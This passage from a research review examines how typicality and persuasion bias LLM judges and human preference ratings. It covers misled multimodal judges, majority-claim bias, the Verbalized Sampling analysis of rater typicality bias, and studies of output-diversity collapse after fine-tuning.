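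Bias explains at most part of the already modest correlation with perplexity. A model that has learned Pennsylvania's capital will assign "Harrisburg" a higher probability than "Philadelphia" and will also choose it as the correct answer, so knowledge alone would produce a correlation. Only cases where the wrong answer is more predictable could reveal a bias, and an overall correlation mixes those cases with the rest.

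### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 model judges images, such as medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer. The judges had no answer key and had to check the answer against the image. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Each answer appeared both alone and with supporting text from GPT-5.4 mini.

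| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification reduced how often judges rejected wrong answers about as much as an argument that used a persuasion technique did. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it alone, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time with a plausible explanation.

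Right answers also benefited, so Cai and colleagues asked whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply more lenient. They used signal detection theory, which estimates these separately from the two rejection rates:

$$d' = z(\text{wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{right answers rejected})$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{wrong answers rejected}) + z(\text{right answers rejected})\right]$$

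The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more willingness to accept. With explanations, the judges mostly became more lenient, as $c$ fell by about 0.4 on average while $d'$ showed no clear change.

The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because they accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But leniency matters a great deal when developers use a judge to estimate a model's accuracy. The model being graded answered 84 of the 180 questions correctly, or 47%. Based on the average rates in the table, the judges would estimate its accuracy at about 67% without explanations and 79% with step-by-step reasoning.

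The answers were the same each time, so the objection that predictable answers are better doesn't apply here. In ordinary use, a good explanation may be a legitimate reason to believe an answer, because right answers may well come with better explanations. In this test, however, both right and wrong answers came with explanations, and the judges could check the image. The judges also made mistakes on questions they could answer. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, their own answers were right 93% of the time, but persuasive arguments reduced how often they rejected deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

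Judges were more willing to accept a wrong answer when the accompanying text supported that particular answer. The experiment doesn't show that predictable wording was responsible. Generic text that only looked like an explanation made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, although such text is probably quite predictable. Step-by-step reasoning taken from another question made them much less willing. Similarly, people's belief in a claim rises more when it fits something they have read than when it only shares the same subject.

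The effect also varied between judges. With explanations, the eight open models rejected wrong answers less often, by about 20 percentage points on average. For four of the six proprietary models, the drop was 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations, although Luna was misled in a further test on different images.

Cai and colleagues tested five prompt changes on ten of the judges, using persuasive arguments. The most effective was telling the judge to be conservative, which increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone. The next was telling it to answer the question itself before grading, which increased rejection by 13%. With either change, judges still accepted more right answers than they had without explanations. But the results depended heavily on the judge. The conservative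 instruction increased Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points, to above its level without explanations, while InternVL3.5 8B's fell by one point.

### Claims about what most people think

Unlike an explanation, a statement that most people prefer an answer gives a judge no reason to accept it beyond its popularity, so it can show whether popularity alone influences the verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this on seven ordinary model judges, five of them from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. For 439 questions, they showed a better and a worse answer and added a false claim that 60% to 90% of people believed the worse one was better. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so the researchers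 counted only changes beyond the rate at which this happens.

Several typed decision models sided with the claimed majority. Across a wider set of tests, which also included fake citations and swapped answer order, the 2026 model judges were less biased than the typed decision models. That overall result doesn't show how much a claimed majority influences any particular judge. The effect of a claimed majority also can't be compared directly with the effect of explanations, because the tasks were different.

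Following the majority can also be reasonable. Most of the tests mainly changed verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure about, and an unsure judge has some reason to follow a majority if popular answers are usually right, although the majority here was invented. The "better" answers in this test were those marked as preferred in datasets for training models, on topics ranging from code to role play, so siding with the majority often meant choosing a less helpful answer, not a false one.

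The typed decision models reacted most strongly to emotional tone. When the researchers rewrote the better answer to a math or science question in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy at picking it fell from 99% to 42%. The drop could reflect a bias against atypical wording, since such a tone is unusual in a math solution, but the models may have penalized the emotion itself. Both answers to each question were meant to reach the correct result, so the judges that chose wrongly were picking a less clear answer rather than a false one.

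## Typicality in the ratings used to train models

If the people who rate answers favor typical ones, a model trained on their ratings will learn to give typical answers more often. The main evidence that raters do this comes from *Verbalized Sampling*, in which Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of the bias, derive its effect on a trained model and propose a prompt that works around it. They based their hypothesis on psychological research into familiarity and ease of processing. But their main test uses ratings of helpfulness, so their results don't directly show that typicality also affects judgments of truth.

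### A bonus for typical answers

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward an answer earns from raters has three parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer actually does the task. The reference model gives that answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, whose logarithm is the answer's log-likelihood, and $\alpha$ sets how much raters reward that log-likelihood. The last term is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

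Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.1. Their log-likelihoods are −0.51 and −2.30, a gap of 1.79. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, typicality raises the more common answer's reward by about 0.90 relative to the other's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would then prefer the more common answer 71% of the time even if the two were equally good.

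A positive $\alpha$ is a bias only if $r_{\text{true}}$ already includes everything that makes typical answers better. Most doubts about the evidence concern whether it does.

### The HelpSteer test

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues needed answers of equal merit, which they found in the HelpSteer dataset. About 200 US raters scored the dataset's 37,120 answers, which one of NVIDIA's language models had written, four for each prompt (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HelpSteer*). They rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

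Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and looked at which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality as the average log-likelihood per token, $\bar\ell$, under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. (A base model has learned only to predict text.) They then fitted

$$P(A \text{ rated more helpful than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\bar\ell_A - \bar\ell_B)}}$$

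The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. According to the fitted formula, an answer's probability of winning rises from about 41% when it is one standard deviation less typical than its rival to about 59% when it is one standard deviation more typical. The rise is 17 percentage points with Llama and 19 with GLM.

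A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for the difference in correctness ratings. The estimates of $\alpha$ were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, but the same comparison gave a larger rise of 28 to 29 points. The published figures imply that answers in this larger set differed about twice as much in likelihood, which is why a smaller $\alpha$ went with a larger effect.

Both analyses exclude pairs with tied helpfulness ratings, because neither answer wins. Each prompt has four answers, which make six pairs, so the whole dataset has about 55,000 pairs. About half of these are missing from the analysis, presumably mostly because of ties. The percentages therefore describe only pairs where raters saw some difference in helpfulness, and the effect across all pairs would be smaller.

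### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the base model assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred answer than to the other one. With no typicality bias and no link between likelihood and quality, the rate would be about 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Preferred answer was more likely (range over five models) |
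|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8% to 61.7% |

The paper describes these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is 1.6 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so that rate could be due to chance. Chance alone would not easily explain the other 19.

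This check is much weaker than the HelpSteer test because it doesn't hold correctness fixed. Raters may have chosen the likelier answer because it was better. Most of the datasets lack separate correctness ratings. The HelpSteer2 dataset has them, but *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, which would leave few pairs with equal correctness and unequal helpfulness.

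Only two of the four datasets, TL;DR and HelpSteer2, consist entirely of human judgments, and TL;DR has the lowest rate for all five models. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 to grade the answers, so its rates are further evidence about a model judge rather than about people.

### How the bias narrows a model's answers

The effect on training follows from the best solution to the standard objective, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

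$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Replacing $r$ with its three parts splits the exponential into three factors:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta} \times e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta} \times e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The factor before it is simply $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, and it combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at the front. That leaves

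$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If raters have no typicality bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which raises the share of answers that were already common.

If the reference model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the trained model tells them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time when $\gamma$ is 2. When $\gamma$ is 4, it tells the most common joke 94% of the time and the rarest less than 0.1% of the time. This is the same as sampling from the reference model at a lower temperature, which makes its most likely outputs even more frequent. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality acts as a tiebreaker between such answers, and that it matters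 most in tasks such as joke writing, where many answers are about equally good.

### When the unusual answer is the correct one

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on answers of equal merit, but their formula can be extended to a common answer that is wrong and an unusual one that is right. Let $p_c$ and $p_u$ be the probabilities of the common and the unusual answer under the reference model, and let $\Delta$ be the correct answer's advantage in true reward. After training, the ratio of correct to wrong answers is

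$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{unusual})}{\pi^*(\text{common})} = \left(\frac{p_u}{p_c}\right)^{\gamma} e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The correct answer leads if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ turns that into a break-even condition:

$$\Delta > (\alpha + \beta)\,\ln\frac{p_c}{p_u}$$

The raters' bias adds to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A bias of 0.5 raises the quality required of an atypical answer by as much as adding 0.5 to the penalty would.

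Suppose the wrong answer starts at 0.6 and the correct one at 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the correct answer's advantage is 1.

| Typicality bias $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Advantage needed | Correct answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.79 | 0.21 |

Before training, the correct answer is one-sixth as common as the wrong one. Training without the bias makes it slightly more common than the wrong one, but this is no longer true once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.06.

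This can happen even when raters prefer the correct answer. With an advantage of 1 and no bias, they choose it 73% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the typicality bonus cuts the advantage to 0.10, and they choose it 53% of the time, yet the trained model gives the wrong answer about five times as often as the correct one. If raters can't tell which answer is right, $\Delta$ is 0 and the wrong answer's lead grows from 6:1 to 36:1.

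Variety can also fall while accuracy improves. If developers keep the same raters ($\alpha$ at 0.5) but cut the penalty $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05, $\gamma$ rises from 2 to 11, and equally good answers collapse towards the most common one. But the correct answer again becomes slightly more likely than the wrong one, by 1.34 to 1, because the weaker penalty also gives the true reward more influence. Accuracy improves only if the raters still prefer the correct answer on balance. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6 they would slightly prefer the wrong one, and weakening the penalty would increase its lead.

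### What the raters may have been rewarding

The break-even condition assumes that $\alpha$ measures a bias, but the HelpSteer estimate may also include other things. The estimate also concerns helpfulness, and training for helpfulness may slightly reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues left helpfulness out of the qualities they trained a model on, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 56.1% to 57.5%.

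People also assigned the correctness ratings. Under HelpSteer's guidelines, they judged both whether a response was free of mistakes and whether it covered everything the instruction required. An accurate but incomplete answer could therefore get the same score of 3 as a complete answer that contains an error.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives reasons to doubt how well raters judge accuracy. The researchers had language models answer in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a sample. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in answers that sounded assertive. In another test, the researchers slipped in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These should have contained about as many factual errors as other answers, but crowdworkers reported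 more, probably because a poor overall impression affected their judgment of the facts.

Neither test varied typicality, but if raters also overlook errors in typical answers, they could give 3 points for correctness to both a conventional answer with a mistake and an unusual answer without one. In that case, $\alpha$ would not include the favor already shown to the conventional answer in its correctness score.

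The estimate could also be too high. Because a five-point scale is coarse, two answers with the same score may differ in accuracy. If the more typical answer is usually the more accurate one, raters who find it more helpful are partly responding to its accuracy.

Clarity is another possible explanation. HelpSteer's coherence rating, which covers consistency, ease of following and freedom from repetition, has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues didn't match on it. Likelihood is known to track coherence. Wang and colleagues use a base model's perplexity to measure it, and report that perplexity could tell Reddit text from a shuffled version 98.5% of the time. Many HelpSteer prompts also ask for a summary or an extract of a supplied text, and an answer that stays close to that text will be more predictable and more useful. The dataset includes the coherence ratings,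 so they could easily be added to the fitted formula as a check.

### A per-token estimate in a whole-answer formula

Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-likelihood per token, but their derivation requires the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For an answer of $N$ tokens, the average is the total divided by $N$, so a per-token $\alpha$ of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-answer $\alpha$ of $0.57/N$.

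HelpSteer answers average 497 characters, or about 125 tokens at the usual four characters per token. Wang and colleagues also report using penalties of 0.005 for reinforcement learning and 0.2 for Direct Preference Optimization when training comparison models on other preference data. These values can show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Penalty $\beta$ | $\gamma$ if 0.57 applies to the whole answer | $\gamma$ if 0.57 applies per token, over 125 tokens |
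|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 115 | 1.9 |

A $\gamma$ of 115 isn't credible, because it would turn a 51–49 split between two equally good answers into about 99 to 1. Real training also stops well short of the theoretical optimum, and rewards from different datasets aren't on the same scale, so we can't use any of these figures to predict what would happen to a particular model. But the table shows that the predicted narrowing could be severe or almost absent, depending on how one reads the same estimate.

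The unit matters even more for correct but unusual answers. Suppose two 125-token answers are identical except that one correctly names Harrisburg and the other wrongly names Philadelphia, which is six times as likely. If the bias applies to the whole answer, the wrong name earns a bonus of 1.02. If it applies per token, averaging the difference over all 125 tokens reduces the bonus to 0.008. A per-token bias would therefore hardly affect a true but surprising fact in an ordinary paragraph. It could still matter for answers that are only a few words long or unusual throughout. The HelpSteer test didn't estimate $\alpha$ separately for short factual answers.

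Using whole-answer likelihoods in the test itself might also have made the estimate of $\alpha$ much smaller or even negative, for reasons unrelated to typicality. Longer answers almost always have lower total likelihood, and raters tend to like detail. Verbosity has a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness in HelpSteer, and length has a correlation of 0.08 with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Comparing answers of equal length would avoid this problem.

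### Other sources of typical answers

A reward model can favor typical answers even if its raters don't. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and to versions with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They then checked whether more frequent English words scored higher.

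| Question asks for | Models scoring frequent words higher | Same, after controlling for how positive the word is |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Positive words are more common in English, which explains much of the pattern for "best" but not for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit a preference for common words from their base models. In that case $\alpha$ would be positive in the reward even if it were zero in the ratings, and cleaning the preference data wouldn't remove it.

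Models also lose much of their variety before preference training starts. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training, which then roughly halved the remaining variety.

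Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found something similar in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, which used short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models. After supervised fine-tuning, stories from one family were 9% less surprising per token to a model from the other family, and stories from the second were 25% less surprising to a model from the first. Preference training did not reduce these figures further. However, stories from after preference training were more familiar to each family's own final model than stories from before it.

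They also used the same models as judges, asking which of two stories was better. If preference data teach a model to value predictable text, training should make it favor the more predictable story more often. No trained model's preference for that story grew by as much as one percentage point, and the data rule out growth of more than about five points even for the pairs that differed most. This is evidence against a strong effect, but it comes from only ten story prompts and two small models. The verdict a model gives when asked may also differ from the reward that shaped its writing.

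Preference training can make a model's outputs less varied even with a perfect reward model, so a loss of variety doesn't by itself show that raters were biased. Zhang and colleagues make a good case that typicality bias contributes, but they don't measure how much of the loss it causes.

### Asking a model for several answers and their probabilities

Verbalized sampling, the remedy that gives the paper its name, requires no retraining. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. With verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for five jokes in a single reply, each with its probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one answer gives the most typical one, but that a model asked for a set with probabilities gives a typical set, which can be close to the range of answers it learned from its original training text. Their proof assumes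 that the model can state those probabilities accurately.

They tested this by asking models to name a US state. Asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 said California 95% of the time. When they asked for all possible answers with probabilities, the stated probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.12, compared with 0.44 for giving every state equal probability and 16.16 for the direct answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with people on behavioral science tasks, supports the general idea. Most general-purpose models described the spread of human responses more accurately than they reproduced it when sampled repeatedly.

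Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of asking over a range of tasks, averaging over several models.

| Measure | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Variety of stories (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Variety of jokes (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Questions with many right answers: share of those answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
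| Same questions: share of the model's answers that were right | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Factual questions: top answer right | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Factual questions: at least one of five answers right | 43.0% | 43.8% | 44.8% |

Most of the improvement in variety comes from asking for a list, and adding probabilities contributes less. In a separate study, people rated how different the two outputs in a pair were on a scale of 1 to 4. For stories, a plain list hardly improved on single requests (2.76 against 2.74), but adding probabilities raised the rating to 3.06. For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from the list.

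Later tests by other researchers are less favorable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question. At 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 92.4% with the simpler prompt, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the simpler prompt. In *Creative Priming* (2026), verbalized sampling produced very varied text, but quality scores fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The judge that gave these scores may itself mark down unusual writing, so the real loss of quality could be smaller.

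Prompting also doesn't change the trained model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that puts some of the base model's layers back into the trained model. This increased variety on open-ended questions even when the researchers were already using verbalized sampling, and the answers remained mostly correct. Verbalized sampling therefore doesn't recover all the variety that training suppressed.

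The last two rows of the table show results for 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. Asking for probabilities did not lower accuracy on average, but the extra variety rarely included a correct answer that five separate requests would have missed. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose by less than two points. Having the model reason step by step before giving a single answer raised that share more, to 47.3%, and combining reasoning with verbalized sampling raised it to 48.5%.

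The benefit could be larger than these averages on questions like the one about Pennsylvania, where the most common answer is wrong, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report those questions separately. Even on those questions, someone would have to pick the right answer out of the five. If the model had learned the common mistake, choosing the answer with the highest stated probability, as the top-answer score does, would favor Philadelphia again.

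## Do fine-tuned models lose correct unusual answers?

Fine-tuned models give less varied answers than the base models they start from, but that doesn't mean they give fewer true ones. Suppose a base model says the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia 50% of the time, Harrisburg 30% and some other town 20%. After fine-tuning, it names a single city 98% of the time. A measure of variety gives the same result whether that city is Philadelphia or Harrisburg, the correct answer, so it can't show whether the model has mostly stopped giving wrong answers or mostly stopped giving the right one.

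Researchers have measured most of the steps by which raters' bias toward typical answers could make a model stop giving correct unusual ones. Raters find typical answers more helpful than less typical answers with the same correctness rating. Reward models pick up biases from small amounts of preference data, and training on their scores amplifies those biases, at least for formatting such as bullet points. Fine-tuned models usually give fewer different answers. But the last step, in which correct unusual answers to factual questions disappear because of the raters' bias, is mainly inferred. Other causes can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, and in math and coding, where a program can check correctness, training mostly makes right answers more frequent.

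### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and repeated each prompt eight times. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to recent releases such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and hammer 95% of the answers about tools. On 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. When Parikh asked the models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

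People's answers are more varied than the models'. In 20 categories for which earlier researchers had recorded US students' first answers, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of people's answers and 69% of the models'. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of people named, but only three of the models' 828 answers were orange. Even the models' less common answers were alike. Mustard made up 91% of their condiment answers other than ketchup. When an earlier panel of 44 models was asked for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

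Parikh tested whether the models were just repeating common words by calculating what would happen if they chose among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in text. The winning answer would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. The standard training objective predicts sharpening, the exaggeration of existing preferences. Sharpening could turn 12% into 63%, but it would also make the most frequent word win, which happened on only 14 of the 96 prompts. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only four of 828 answers about vegetables, while "carrot" made up 92%.

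This rules out word frequency as the explanation, but not typicality. A carrot can be a more typical vegetable than a potato even if people write "potato" more often. Parikh also found that base models already favored the census winners. Given about six leading answers, they ranked the winner first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning then made the models give those answers more often. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the share of answers that matched the census winner rose from 23% to 54% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reached only 57% by the end of training. Part of the first increase reflects the base model learning to answer questions at all.

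The census can't show a loss of truth, because any real tree is a correct answer to "Name a tree."

### One meaning per question

TruthfulQA is a better test of whether fine-tuned models lose correct unusual answers, because its 817 questions target common misconceptions. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. The test has been public long enough that current models may have learned its answers, so a high score is now weak evidence of how a model handles misconceptions outside its training data. Researchers still use it to study how training changes small open models.

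Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, had a fine-tuned model answer 790 of the questions ten times each. All ten answers counted as having the same meaning on 40% of the questions when Liu compared the pairs of adjacent letters in each answer, and on 79% when Liu compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

Neither figure is reliable. On the first 200 questions, the letter-pair method gave 28.5%, but a stricter method, which required two answers to imply each other, gave 6% to 9%. Longer answers also matched less often. On 50 questions, the letter-pair rate fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200. A higher matching threshold requires answers to be more similar, so it should make matches rarer, but the reported rate rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5.

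Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is more useful, because Liu applied the same method to both. The table shows how often all ten answers matched by the letter-pair method on the first 200 questions.

| Fine-tuned model | Its base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning severely narrowed the range of Qwen's answers but barely narrowed Tulu's, so the size of the effect depends on the model and how its developers trained it.

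Liu's measure compares answers with one another and doesn't check whether they are true. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the fine-tuned model correctly said in all ten answers that they pass harmlessly through the body. If the base model sometimes repeated a myth, losing that variety was an improvement. Asked what Paul Revere said during his midnight ride, the fine-tuned model still gave both the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and the historical version, "The Regulars are coming out".

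### Dropped mistakes and dropped correct answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the loss of varied mistakes from the loss of varied correct answers. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training, and collected 16 answers to every question. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If training has only reduced the variety of a model's mistakes, its correct answers should be as varied as before.

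| Task | Share of the lost variety that was also lost among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Math problems | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

On the programming tasks, most of the lost variety was therefore among incorrect programs, although the correct programs also became more alike in structure. On the other tasks, correct answers became considerably less varied. A math problem usually has one right answer, so on those tasks the explanations became less varied. On a set of grade-school math problems, the base model was right on 56% of attempts and the final reasoning model on 93%. Both solved almost all the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so training had made correct answers more frequent without removing many of them.

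Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety on TruthfulQA, using the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. They followed two versions of the model: Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

| Stage of training | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| After training on example answers | 0.119 | 0.327 |
| After preference training | 0.074 | 0.158 |
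| After reinforcement learning | 0.075 | 0.115 |

Instruct lost most of its variety in preference training, when biased ratings would affect it directly. Think lost most of its variety earlier, while learning from example answers written by two other models. Raters' bias could have contributed indirectly at that stage, because developers often take example answers from models that have already had preference training. Example answers can also restore variety. The developers started Instruct's training from Think, which had already lost variety, and a broader set of examples brought Instruct's variety nearly back to the base model's level.

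On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer, for every model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models had settled on the misconceptions, and that narrowing amplifies an error when the leading answer is wrong. The sharpening formula predicts the same thing, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because it compares two ways of getting an answer from one model rather than the same model before and after training. The most frequent answer was also less accurate for the base model and for versions that had lost hardly any variety, so narrowing can't be the whole explanation. The single answers came from always choosing the most probable next word, and a model whose leading answer is a misconception would often give that misconception under this method too.

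Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer experiment compares accuracy under different training. Leaving out helpfulness ratings produced a small gain, but this could have many causes, since helpfulness covers much more than typicality.

### Narrowing without biased raters

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that training can make a model too uniform even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If training only maximizes reward, the best strategy is always to give the highest-scoring answer, so a 51% to 49% preference among raters becomes 100% to 0% in the model's answers.

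The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this extreme, but it also makes the trained model inherit the reference model's biases. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reference model names apples 80% of the time, the trained model names apples about 90% of the time when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it names oranges only about once in 19,000 answers. Xiao and colleagues call this near disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

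The proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best solution reproduces the raters' split. In tests on two models, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. Reproducing the split is a sensible goal for matters of taste, but a poor one for matters of fact. If 70% of raters preferred Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania, a model that matched them would be wrong 30% of the time, and preference collapse would make it more accurate by favoring the majority's answer.

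Training can also narrow answers without any raters. In the toy models of *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward depended only on whether an output was valid. The share of valid outputs rose to 99.6% while variety collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to narrow, and that the usual penalty only restrains it.

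Limited data is another possible cause. Suppose a language uses two words equally often after some phrase, so two random uses match half the time. From small samples, one model learns a 70–30 split and another learns a 30–70 split. Their average is correct, but two random outputs from either model match 58% of the time.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* by training 10,000 small GPT models on each of two artificial languages. They found that limited data can make models too varied or too uniform. Models that started from random settings were too varied when they had very little data, because they hadn't yet learned which words were common, but were mostly too uniform when they had somewhat more. Models that started out favoring common words were too uniform.

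With enough data, the problem largely disappeared. The researchers also fine-tuned four existing language models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the four began with answers that matched one another 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model more uniform than its examples. But these examples were what people say, so a model trained this way on people's answers about the capital of Pennsylvania would reproduce the popular mistake along with the variety.

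Very little preference data can also make models more alike in format. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every answer containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that differed only in whether they used a list, the reward model chose the list 51% of the time. When the researchers added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list, equal to 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained with these biased reward models used more lists and bold text, although use also increased with the reward model trained on the cleaned data.

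A few hundred pairs favoring typical answers might also bias a reward model, but this experiment doesn't show that. A list is much easier to detect than a conventional claim, and adding bullet points to a true answer doesn't make it false.

### Rare correct solutions

If a program checks the answers, a preference for typical ones can't enter through the reward. Developers of reasoning models often use this kind of reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer is correct or its code passes tests. Even so, training might strengthen solutions the model already finds often and lose those it finds rarely. If a model solves a problem only once in 100 attempts, its usual answer is wrong and the correct one is unusual, as with Harrisburg.

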